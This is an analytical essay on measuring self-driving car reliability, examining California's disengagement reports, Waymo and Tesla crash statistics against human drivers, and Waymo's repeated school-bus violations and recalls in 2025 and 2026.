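In 2021, Waymo's miles per disengagement fell to about a quarter of the 2020 figure, and by 2025 it still hadn't recovered. If it had kept doubling every 13 months, it would have reached about 720,000 miles in 2025 instead of 19,234. The table has no rows for 2022 and 2024, but Consumer Watchdog reports that Waymo did worse in 2024 than in 2025, so it didn't recover that year either.

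Waymo's driverless service grew quickly in the same period. Waymo reports that by December 2025 its cars had driven 170.7 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the car), compared with about 14 million test miles in the table. The company probably wouldn't have removed drivers on this scale if reliability hadn't improved, and its crash record in driverless service doesn't suggest a lack of improvement.

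One explanation is that the best software left the sample. All the test cars had safety drivers until 2019, as Juliussen (2024), in *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023*, notes, and companies have reported few disengagements from driverless cars since. A car with nobody at the wheel has no safety driver to take over. Once a company moves from testing to offering a public service under a deployment permit, it doesn't have to report disengagements at all, as the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains. (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

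Miles can leave the reports quickly. Statewide driverless test miles fell from 3.27 million in 2023 to 0.55 million in 2024, according to The Robot Report and the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Much of the drop came from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, which drove 2.06 million of the 2023 miles before the state suspended its permits. But Waymo drove another 1.19 million in 2023, so its driverless test miles must also have fallen by at least half in 2024, while it was expanding its service.

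Meanwhile, the remaining test cars went to harder places with newer equipment. Waymo blamed the 2021 fall on the introduction of a new vehicle, according to a story carried by techyes. Analysts at the research firm IDTechEx, quoted in Inside Autonomous Vehicles, pointed to the company's move into San Francisco, which has dense traffic and many cyclists. Both explanations could be right, and there is no way to separate the two effects using the reports. Waymo had said two years earlier that it looked for challenging places to test and expected more disengagements in new territory, as Bishop and Bloomfield's theory would also predict.

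These two changes can make the reported figures improve less than reliability does. Suppose a company splits its test miles equally between a suburb, where its cars go 100,000 miles per disengagement, and a city, where they go 5,000. Its reported figure is about 9,500. A year later, the cars go twice as far per disengagement in both places, and the company starts a public driverless service in the suburb. Only the city miles remain in the report, at 10,000 per disengagement, so the reported figure has risen by about 5% even though reliability has doubled.

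The same selection could also make a company's results look better. If it stopped testing in the city and kept its drivers in the suburb, its figure would rise tenfold with no change to the software. Waymo told the state in its 2016 filing that it tested to gather data, not to minimize disengagements. That is sensible engineering, but it means the company was never trying to improve the figure in the table.

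### Companies decided what counted

A single count of disengagements can include very different events. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), by the self-driving consultant Brad Templeton, lists what a company may find when it replays a takeover in a simulator. The driver may have been overcautious, or another road user may have been at fault. The car may have been about to do something undesirable but harmless, do something dangerous with nobody nearby to hurt, or hit someone.

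Companies also used different criteria for which disengagements to report. According to The Robot Report, some included a takeover even when the replay showed that the car would have handled the situation, while others left such cases out. Templeton's earlier Robohub article, *California publishes robocar intervention reports* (2017), points out that Cruise listed mostly "planned" disengagements, which in theory didn't belong in the reports, and left out the unplanned ones it was supposed to include.

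This discretion makes the best results hard to interpret. In 2023 Cruise reported no disengagements in more than 580,000 miles with safety drivers. By the rule of three, that would put its rate below one per 195,000 miles. According to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness*, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian that October after another car had thrown her into its path, then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. California withdrew Cruise's driverless permissions. Readers of the disengagement report could not have learned from it that the cars could make this mistake, though the accident doesn't prove that the zero was false, because the zero covered only cars with safety drivers.

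Comparing disengagements directly with crashes is also misleading, because most disengagements would not have ended in a collision. The same article compares Waymo's 17,311 miles per disengagement in 2023 with a human collision about every 200,000 miles and concludes that Waymo's figure "isn't great." This comparison makes the car look far worse than it is. Companies reported 6,570 disengagements in 2023 alone, while the article's review of California's collision log found 288 collisions in self-driving mode from 2019 to 2023 and attributed 22 of them to the driving system. Those 22 collisions understate the danger of the software by itself, because safety drivers prevented an unknown number of others.

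### Why the figures can't rank companies

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, used the 2025 reports to criticize Nuro, a company supplying the technology for a planned Uber robotaxi:

| Company | Test miles in 2025 | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The companies' own histories make it hard to believe that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is three times as reliable as Waymo and 94 times as reliable as Nuro, as the reports suggest if taken at face value. Zoox averaged 1,627 miles per disengagement in 2020 and 177,602 in 2023, a gain of two nines in three years. By 2025 its average had fallen by two-thirds. Zoox reported only four disengagements in 2023, so its true average that year could plausibly have been anywhere between 70,000 and 650,000 miles.

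Nuro's miles per disengagement instead fell from 5,034 in 2020 to 2,044 in 2024 and 646 in 2025. A change in what Nuro was testing seems the better explanation, since it is now preparing a robotaxi on a new vehicle. Its software is unlikely to have become eight times worse in five years. The total mileage supports Consumer Watchdog's criticism better than the disengagement rate does, because 157,561 miles is little testing for a service that Uber hopes to run with 20,000 cars.

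Pandaily's *Chinese Auto Firms Shine in California DMV's Autonomous Driving Reports* describes the same kind of ranking in 2021, which put AutoX, Didi and Argo ahead of Waymo, although each of the three had reported only one disengagement. Tesla isn't in the 2020 ranking. Crowe explains that companies didn't have to report on driver-assistance systems, which included Tesla's Full Self-Driving.

The DMV warned that it hadn't designed the reports for comparing companies. Companies still made such comparisons when the results favored them. In a blog post that Crowe quotes, Cruise advertised its lack of disengagements in the last three months of 2020 as a tenfold improvement in a year.

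### California replaces the measure

The DMV's April 2025 draft rules would have kept disengagement reports and made them monthly, according to Mondaq's *Californian autonomous vehicles get a revised regulatory load if new DMV law*. Companies objected that drivers often take over for routine reasons unrelated to safety. The DMV accepted the argument and removed the requirement from its revised draft that December. It published the last annual figures in February 2026 and adopted the new rules on April 28.

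The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights." The argument came from the companies that had to file the reports, but their erratic figures support it.

The replacement is a set of narrower measures:

- For test cars with a driver, companies report takeovers in response to a system failure, which the DMV defines as a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.
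- For driverless cars, they report immobilizations, when a car gets stuck.
- For all test cars, they report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. An event counts if the car slows by 3 meters per second or more, at over 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second.
- Crash reports now follow the federal format, and police can send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law.

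Companies also have to report the miles they drive in public service, which the old reports left out. Testing data are due monthly and most service data quarterly, with the first deadlines in August and September 2026, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). The data again include the most mature software, and for the first time they can be used to calculate a driverless service's immobilizations per mile in California.

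The definition of a system failure may create a new gap, because it is unclear whether it covers a car that misjudges what a cyclist will do while every part works as designed. The DMV's list of possible causes includes the actions of other road users, which suggests that such a case could count, but a company could argue that nothing had failed. Rare situations that the designers didn't foresee are a large part of the long tail, so how much of it gets reported will depend heavily on how companies read the definition. The hard-braking reports will catch some of these cases, but only during testing.

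The new rules also require a company to test for 50,000 miles with cars, or 500,000 with heavy trucks, before moving on from each phase of testing, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Driving 50,000 miles without a failure shows only that failures occur less than about once in 17,000 miles. Templeton puts the human rate of police-reported crashes at about one per 500,000 miles. The DMV therefore also asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

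### Could AI-assisted engineering show up in these figures?

The rise from 2015 to 2020 is reasonable evidence that Waymo's cars became more reliable, by roughly one nine, at the driving they were doing at the time. It came before AI systems could write and debug large amounts of code, so it gives a rough baseline for the pace of progress without that help. After 2020, too much else changed for the figures to show whether the pace rose or fell.

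If AI help had halved the doubling time of Waymo's miles per disengagement at the start of 2024, from 13 months to six and a half, the figure two years later would have been about 3.6 times what it would have been without that help. New vehicles and new streets could hide that whole effect, since they cut miles per disengagement by a factor of 3.8 in 2021 alone.

The figures rose by 11% between 2023 and 2025, but with 212 and 174 disengagements in those years, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 9% fall to a 36% rise. This roughly flat trend could mean either that AI assistance has done nothing for reliability or that it has produced large gains on streets that no longer appear in the reports. The filings also don't record which engineering tools a company used.

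To measure how quickly its software became more reliable, a company would have to keep the cars, the streets and the definition of a failure the same while changing only the software. Waymo could do part of this in its simulator by replaying the same recorded takeovers with each year's software, but California never asked companies for such a comparison.

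## Waymo and Tesla from demonstration to driverless service

California's disengagement figures no longer cover most of Waymo's driverless cars, but anyone can still calculate the cars' crash rate from the crashes that companies must report to federal regulators and the rider-only mileage that Waymo publishes. Tesla has far more supervised miles than Waymo but far fewer driverless ones.

### From a Prius to 271 million miles

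In 2009, around a dozen Google engineers fitted a Prius with off-the-shelf sensors and a PC to see how hard it would be to make the car drive itself, according to the University of Michigan's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses “prescience and patience”* (2025). The team aimed to drive 100,000 miles autonomously and to complete ten 100-mile routes without a human stepping in. It met both goals in about 18 months, according to *Lessons from Dmitri Dolgov*, a collection of remarks by one of those engineers, now Waymo's co-CEO.

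The later public launches took much longer. Their dates below come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, summarizes its own study.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts the project |
| About 2010 | The team meets both of its first goals |
| October 2015 | First fully driverless ride on public roads, in Austin |
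| 2020 | Public driverless service in the Phoenix area |
| 2022 | San Francisco |
| 2023 | Los Angeles |
| 2024 | Limited service in Austin |
| March 2026 | Public riders in ten cities, with about 3,000 cars |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million rider-only miles |

The 2015 ride was still a demonstration. Waymo took another five years to offer driverless rides to the public, and even then only in and around Chandler, a suburb that Dolgov rates as low to medium in difficulty.

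Dolgov says the first 100 million driverless miles took about 15 years and the next 100 million about seven months. That mostly reflects growth in the number of cars on the road, and a fleet can drive ten times as many miles without becoming more reliable per mile.

### The demonstration's share of the work

Dolgov told John Collison on the podcast Cheeky Pint in March 2026 that getting started in self-driving is "deceptively easy," and cited the rule of thumb that each further nine takes ten times more. In a talk at Y Combinator, a startup investor, he said the demonstration was at best 1% of the work, according to Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, a machine-written summary. The summary also calls the demonstration the "first 90%," which probably refers to the first nine of performance.

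The 1% figure and the tenfold rule agree if the product needs three nines, because the first nine would then be 1/(1 + 10 + 100), or 0.9%, of the work. If the product needs five nines, the first would be only 0.009%. Dolgov said "at best", so his figure is consistent with that smaller share too, but neither the figure nor the rule is a measurement.

The demonstration took a larger share of the calendar time, since 18 months is about 9% of the 17 years since 2009. Its share of the work was smaller because the team grew. A dozen engineers working for 18 months put in 18 person-years. If that was 1% of all the work so far, the project has averaged only about 115 people since, and a company that runs 3,000 cars has very likely employed more. The 1% estimate is therefore plausible, and may even overstate the demonstration's share. It also implies that Waymo kept the later nines from taking ten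 times as long each by putting far more people and money into them.

Dolgov thinks AI breakthroughs mainly help at the start, where they "drastically reshape that early part of the curve." One of his examples is EMMA, a Waymo research project that uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and text. Engineers can train an off-the-shelf model of this kind to produce a path for the car instead of a sentence. He says the result drives surprisingly well in ordinary conditions but is orders of magnitude short of what a driverless service needs.

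If he is right, better AI shortens the wait for a demonstration much more than the wait for a service. But Waymo has an interest in saying so. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the company's biggest advantage is its head start and that rapid advances in AI could still open a faster path.

Waymo's history also includes an example of AI improving reliability quickly. *Lessons from Dmitri Dolgov* cites a 2018 account in which Dolgov said that deep neural networks had cut the error rate of pedestrian detection 100-fold within months, a gain of two nines for one part of the system. The whole car gained much less, since it can fail in many other ways, but the example suggests that a new method can sometimes add nines much faster than more work on the old one.

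### How to compare a robotaxi with human drivers

Calculating Waymo's crash rate is easier than finding a fair human rate to compare it with. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where it operates. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes.

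The comparison with human drivers has to count crashed vehicles, not crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company's records cover only its own car, so the matching human figure is one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Nationally, there are 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles. Using the lower figure would make a robotaxi with an average human record look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

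Waymo also raises the human injury rate because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. The corrected human rate is 3.77 per million miles and Waymo's is 0.67, which is 82% lower. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate its cars' advantage slightly.

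The average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and old cars with few safety features. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* says a better comparison would be with new cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles that comes close to that comparison. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains little of the gap, but the study was not independent, because Waymo took part in it with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

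Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough. It has driven nearly the 275 million miles that RAND's easiest test requires, but that test allows no deaths.

The best independent check is the study by IIHS, which removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure despite the different method.

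The results for individual cities varied more. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could calculate these rates only for Waymo, because other companies don't have to publish their driverless mileage and generally don't.

### Three serious crashes

Kusano and other researchers, mostly at Waymo, found in a 2025 paper that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over their first 56.7 million rider-only miles than human drivers would have had. Waymo reported larger reductions in three data releases in 2026. The first is *From the road* (2026), and CleanTechnica quotes the second.

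| Rider-only miles | Serious-injury crashes | Airbag crashes | All injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170.7 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 271.3 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

Each figure in the first column of percentages covers all the miles since the service began, so the figures don't necessarily show steady improvement. We can work out the number of crashes behind them. At 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.8%, so human drivers would have had 58 and Waymo had three. The same calculation at 220 million miles also gives three. At 170.7 million miles, the June human rate implies about 36 expected crashes, and 8% of 36 is again about three.

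Waymo seems to have had no new serious-injury crash in its latest 100 million miles, over which human drivers would have had more than 20. That is an excellent result, but it doesn't show that the cars got better during this period. At their earlier rate, they would have had 1.8 serious crashes on average over those miles, with a 17% chance of having none. The rise from 92% to 95% comes from the same three crashes being spread over more miles.

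Because there are so few crashes, the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%. The latest count of serious crashes may also rise, since Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown until it has checked the police report.

Injury crashes are common enough to give a more useful rate between releases. The reported reductions imply about 155 injury crashes at 220 million miles and 183 at 271.3 million, or about 28 in the latest 51 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 162 over that distance, so Waymo's cars had 83% fewer. Because the published percentages are rounded, the reduction could be anywhere from 80% to 86%. By this measure, Waymo's cars stayed about as safe relative to human drivers as before.

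That is still an achievement, because Waymo was expanding its service area and starting to serve airports. But a company adding a nine of reliability every two years would cut its failure rate by a quarter in three months, and the figures show no clear sign of such a drop.

### Who hits whom?

Part of the explanation may be that Waymo can't prevent many of the remaining crashes. At intersections, its cars have had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. They have had 88 injury crashes in which one car ran into the back of another, only 48% fewer than the 169 human drivers would have had. These 88 make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

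Waymo's published totals don't separate rear-end crashes in which its car hit another from those in which another car hit it, but we can make a rough estimate. Each two-car rear-end crash has one car that strikes and one that is struck, so the average driver is struck in about half of their rear-end crashes. Human drivers covering Waymo's miles would therefore have been hit from behind about 85 times. Waymo's total of 88 rear-end crashes is what we would expect if its cars almost never ran into the car ahead but other drivers hit them as often as they hit anyone else.

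Other combinations could produce the same total. For example, Waymo's cars might brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them, and get hit more often than human-driven cars in some situations and less often in others. The individual crash reports would be better evidence on this than the totals.

If the estimate is right, however, even perfect driving by Waymo would leave 85 injury crashes. That is 8% of the 1,024 that human drivers would have had, so the reduction could reach only about 92%. If Waymo made all its other injury crashes ten times rarer, gaining a full nine on the failures it can control, its total would fall from 183 to about 95, a gain of less than a third of a nine. Large gains in reliability would therefore be hard to see in this measure.

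Better software can prevent some crashes in which another driver hits the car from behind, because braking earlier and more gently gives that driver more time to react. Still, measuring the effect of AI-assisted engineering requires a count of the crashes that the software could have prevented. Waymo doesn't publish that count and says that fault is a legal question.

### A new city and a new kind of road

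Atlanta entered Waymo's published comparison in 2026. Over 8.6 million miles there, the injury crash rate of Waymo's cars was 87% lower than that of local human drivers, a slightly larger reduction than in all cities combined. Waymo's software seems to have moved to Atlanta with little loss of reliability, unlike the telephone switches Bishop and Bloomfield studied, which became less reliable when customers installed them at new sites.

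In April and May 2026, Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones. The company temporarily restricted where its cars could drive and then recalled nearly 3,900 of them, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Dolgov had put the fleet at about 3,000 cars in March, so the recall probably covered all of it.

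He had also explained in March that freeways are difficult because, although not much happens on them most of the time, the rare events are complicated and the cars are moving fast. The energy in a crash grows with the square of the speed, so a car has 4.7 times as much energy at 65 miles per hour as at 30. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets give engineers few chances to see how the software handles a closed freeway ramp.

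These failures don't appear in the 95% figure, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets.

The temporary restriction is also a quick way to gain reliability. It lowered the risk by keeping the cars away from places where the fault mattered, so Waymo didn't have to diagnose the fault, repair it or confirm the repair first. But it also reduced the cars' capability. If a company measured only failures per mile, restricting where its cars drive could look like an improvement in its software.

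### Tesla took the supervised route

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes while the owner watches the road. Owners have driven billions of miles with it, many times Waymo's total. Yet Tesla removed the safety monitors from its robotaxis only on January 22, 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company. Waymo had opened its driverless service to the public more than five years earlier.

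Tesla has accumulated more miles than Waymo, but Waymo reached driverless service first, which suggests that miles alone don't produce reliability. Supervised driving exposes the software to rare situations, but when a human intervenes, engineers have to judge whether the car would have crashed, as they do with California's disengagements. Supervised miles are therefore better for finding possible failures than for confirming that the car can operate without a driver.

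Tesla's reliance on cameras is another possible reason. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo's executives blame Tesla's whole approach of trying to develop driver assistance into full autonomy. Dolgov calls the two different problems, and Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Waymo describes the approach as a "false summit." That is a competitor's opinion, and Tesla's driverless service is at least some evidence against it.

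Tesla's supervised record is difficult to judge from outside. The company reported 236 crashes with driver assistance for July 2026, up from 135 for March, and four of the July crashes killed seven people in total (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Regulators require a report if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whoever caused the crash. We also can't calculate a crash rate from these counts without knowing the mileage.

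Motorhead argues that the crash rate has got worse. It counts 950 driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments from January to September, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, and says that mileage grew more slowly. Tesla says that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, which Motorhead disputes. Lambert adds that in the four fatal cases Tesla withheld the crash description, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved area. Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether updates are making the system safer.

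### What zero injuries can show

Tesla's early driverless claims rested on few miles. In July 2026, its AI chief told investors that the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Human drivers would have had only about one injury crash over that distance.

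Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, in October, drew on more data. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief, the fleet had driven 4.99 million kilometers (about 3.1 million miles) by October 18. Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance.

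The table shows how unlikely zero crashes would be at several crash rates. The first two rows use Tesla's human benchmarks, and the others use Waymo's data.

| Rate to compare with | Crashes expected in 3.1 million miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Human injury crashes | 9 | 0.01% |
| Human airbag crashes | 4 | 2% |
| Waymo's injury crashes | 2.1 | 12% |
| Human serious-injury crashes | 0.65 | 52% |

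If Tesla's count is complete, its cars very probably have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. By the rule of three, their rate is below a third of the human rate with 95% confidence. But the record can't show that Tesla's cars are as safe as Waymo's, and it provides almost no evidence about serious injuries, because an average human driver would have an even chance of the same clean record.

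The count may be incomplete. Motorhead found 24 driverless Tesla crashes in the federal reports through September, including one in August or September that sent someone to the hospital. The two accounts can both be right only if they define a driverless crash or an injury differently. Adding that crash raises the 95% limit to about half the human rate, so Tesla's cars still do better than human drivers.

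The mileage is uncertain too. Tesla's total includes miles from California, where, according to Motorhead, the company can't offer paid driverless rides. Some of those miles may have been driven with a person in the car.

The driverless crash counts don't give much support to Motorhead's headline claim that the robotaxis have become less safe than humans. Crashes increased in August and September largely because the fleet drove more. It had nine reported crashes in perhaps 450,000 miles through July, and 15 over the next 1.5 million miles. The rate fell from about 20 crashes per million miles to about 10, although with so few crashes the drop could be chance.

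We also can't tell from the reports whether 10 crashes per million miles is worse than human driving. The IIHS figures imply that human drivers have about four police-reportable crashes per million miles. IIHS judged only 22% of the driverless-car reports it examined to be that serious. If the same share applied to Tesla, its rate since January would be about 2.6 per million miles, below the human rate. If all 24 crashes were that serious, its rate would be 12, three times the human rate. The reporting rules changed in 2025 to exclude more minor incidents, so Tesla's share is probably higher than 22%.

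Motorhead makes a stronger point about remote drivers. In five Tesla robotaxi crashes, three of them since the monitors left, a human operator was driving the car by remote control. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the operator took over. Waymo's remote staff give its cars advice, and Motorhead found no Waymo or Zoox crash report that describes a person driving remotely. Each time a Tesla gets stuck and needs a remote driver, its software has failed, but a record of injuries doesn't include that failure if nobody gets hurt.

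### Has AI made it faster to open a city?

Tesla removed its safety monitors within about seven months of launching its robotaxi service, while Waymo took almost five years to go from its first driverless public ride to a public service. Newer AI may well have helped Tesla move faster, but Tesla could also learn from Waymo's example, and it has much less evidence of reliability so far. It is better to compare Waymo's launches with one another, because the company and its safety process differ less between them.

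Dolgov says Waymo took about eight years to go from its first rider-only driving to public riders in four cities. In early 2026, the company opened four new cities to riders on a single day. The shared opening date is little evidence that preparation got faster, because a company that spends two years preparing each of four cities can also open them all on the same day if it works on them at the same time.

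Working in parallel takes cars, staff and money, and Waymo has much more of all three than it had in 2020. To separate the effect of better tools from the effect of these added resources, we would need to know how much time and labor each city took from the first test drive to the first paying rider. Dolgov says only that a launch involves drastically fewer manual steps than it did five years ago.

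There are still good reasons to think AI helped. Dolgov credits much of the expansion to the fifth generation of Waymo's system, which replaced many small models with a design built around AI. Engineers gathered data from across the United States and designed for conditions such as fog and dense traffic instead of for one city at a time. He also says models with general knowledge of the world now handle some new situations with few or no examples. Atlanta's crash record suggests these skills carry over.

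Waymo still has to do local work when it expands to a new place. Dolgov says it has to collect data in London, adapt the software and validate it before its San Francisco driver can operate there. Winter weather requires heated sensors and new work on controlling the car on slippery roads.

These are examples of better AI inside the car. The clearest example of AI that helps engineers is Waymo's Critic, an AI system that looks for bad driving on the road and in simulation. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic examines the millions of miles the fleet drives each week, leaving engineers to concentrate on the hardest cases. At an average of 25 miles per hour, four million miles is 160,000 hours of driving, which would take 4,000 people working full time a week to watch at normal speed.

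Studying near misses could greatly speed up the search for failures. They are much more common than crashes, and a car that passes too close to a cyclist reveals a fault without hitting anyone. Waymo's fleet covered about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or about four million a week. If the failure rate falls in proportion to total use, the next nine requires about 2.4 billion more miles, which would take almost 12 years at that pace without such help.

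However, the Critic can flag only what it recognizes as bad driving. Waymo says it keeps the driving software from "grading its own homework," but Dolgov explains that the driver, the simulator and the Critic all come from the same foundation model, a large general model that engineers train for each job. If that model represents a kind of closed ramp incorrectly, the Critic might fail to flag the driver's mistake. Waymo's separate safety layer in the car checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, which should catch some shared errors, but without failures on real roads it is hard to know how many it misses.

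## Waymo's school bus failures before and after the repair

In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a stop sign on the side of the bus) is extended. No child was reported hurt in these incidents. Federal agencies and a school district published enough documents about the incidents for outsiders to follow one kind of failure through all four steps, from finding it to confirming the repair.

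### From a news video to a recall query

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and continued past the stop arm. Michigan Public (2025) reports that a local station, WXIA-TV, aired video of a Waymo passing a school bus that month. NHTSA opened an inquiry on October 17. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

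The Atlanta case led the Austin school district to review footage from its own buses' cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. In a November 20 letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

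By then Waymo had already installed a repair, updating its cars between November 5 and November 17. Waymo told regulators in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that some cars stopping for a school bus had driven on too early because the software classified them as being in the bus's way. On December 10 it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

The district complained that five of the 19 violations came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo said that updates were in place. Those five cars may have been running the old software, because FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 to November 14, when the rollout was still under way. The December recall brought no new software, because every car already had the November update when Waymo filed it, though critics count the update and the recall as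 two failed repairs.

The violations after November 17 are better evidence against the repair. On December 1, a Waymo passed an Austin bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, the district's police chief said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses for a day of data collection, but more violations followed, including on January 12 and 14. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, opened its own investigation on January 23, according to Education Week (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the agency later added a violation from March 25.

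On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether Waymo's recall repair was adequate. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

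### January 12: a wrong answer from a person

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo driving east on a five-lane street in Austin at about 7:55 that morning, when a westbound bus stopped to pick up students. The Waymo stopped first, and three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the cars in uncertain situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. The agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No," and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

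This failure seems different from the one Waymo had repaired. The software stopped the car, kept it stopped while other drivers passed, and sent a request for help. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report doesn't explain why the agent answered "No."

Human help of this kind limits how reliable the whole system can be. Suppose the cars ask for help at one school bus in ten and the agents are wrong 1% of the time. One encounter in 1,000 would then end in a violation even if the software never made a mistake of its own. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, according to Education Week. At 3,000 encounters a week, these hypothetical rates would lead to three violations a week.

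Waymo could lower that number by training the agents better or by having the software ask less often. It could also program the car to stay stopped whenever its sensors still detect an extended stop arm, whatever the agent says. That would take little code, and an unnecessary wait usually lasts only a minute or two. Forty days earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped school bus.

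### How often do human drivers do this?

Human drivers often pass Austin's school buses illegally. The district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024 and now records a little over 7,000 violations a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. With about 180 school days in a year, that is roughly one violation per bus every 13 school days. Waymo's 24 violations by mid-January are a tiny share of the total, but Waymo had very few cars in the city.

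In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Phil Koopman compares violation rates per car. Koopman has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years and is one of Waymo's sharper critics. He estimates that Waymo has 200 cars in Austin, which gives 12 violations per 100 cars, compared with about one per 100 for everyone else.

Robotaxis drive much more than private cars, though. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 cars work out to 1,000 miles per car each week, compared with perhaps 230 for a private car. Adjusting for mileage cuts Koopman's ratio from 12 to about three. But Waymo's violations came in about half a school year, so if the 7,000 human violations cover a full year, the ratio rises to about six.

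Waymo believes the November update made its cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The fairest comparison would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how many of these encounters each car had, but no public figure exists, so Waymo's belief is hard to check. Based on the rough numbers available, its cars were probably worse than human drivers in Austin that autumn.

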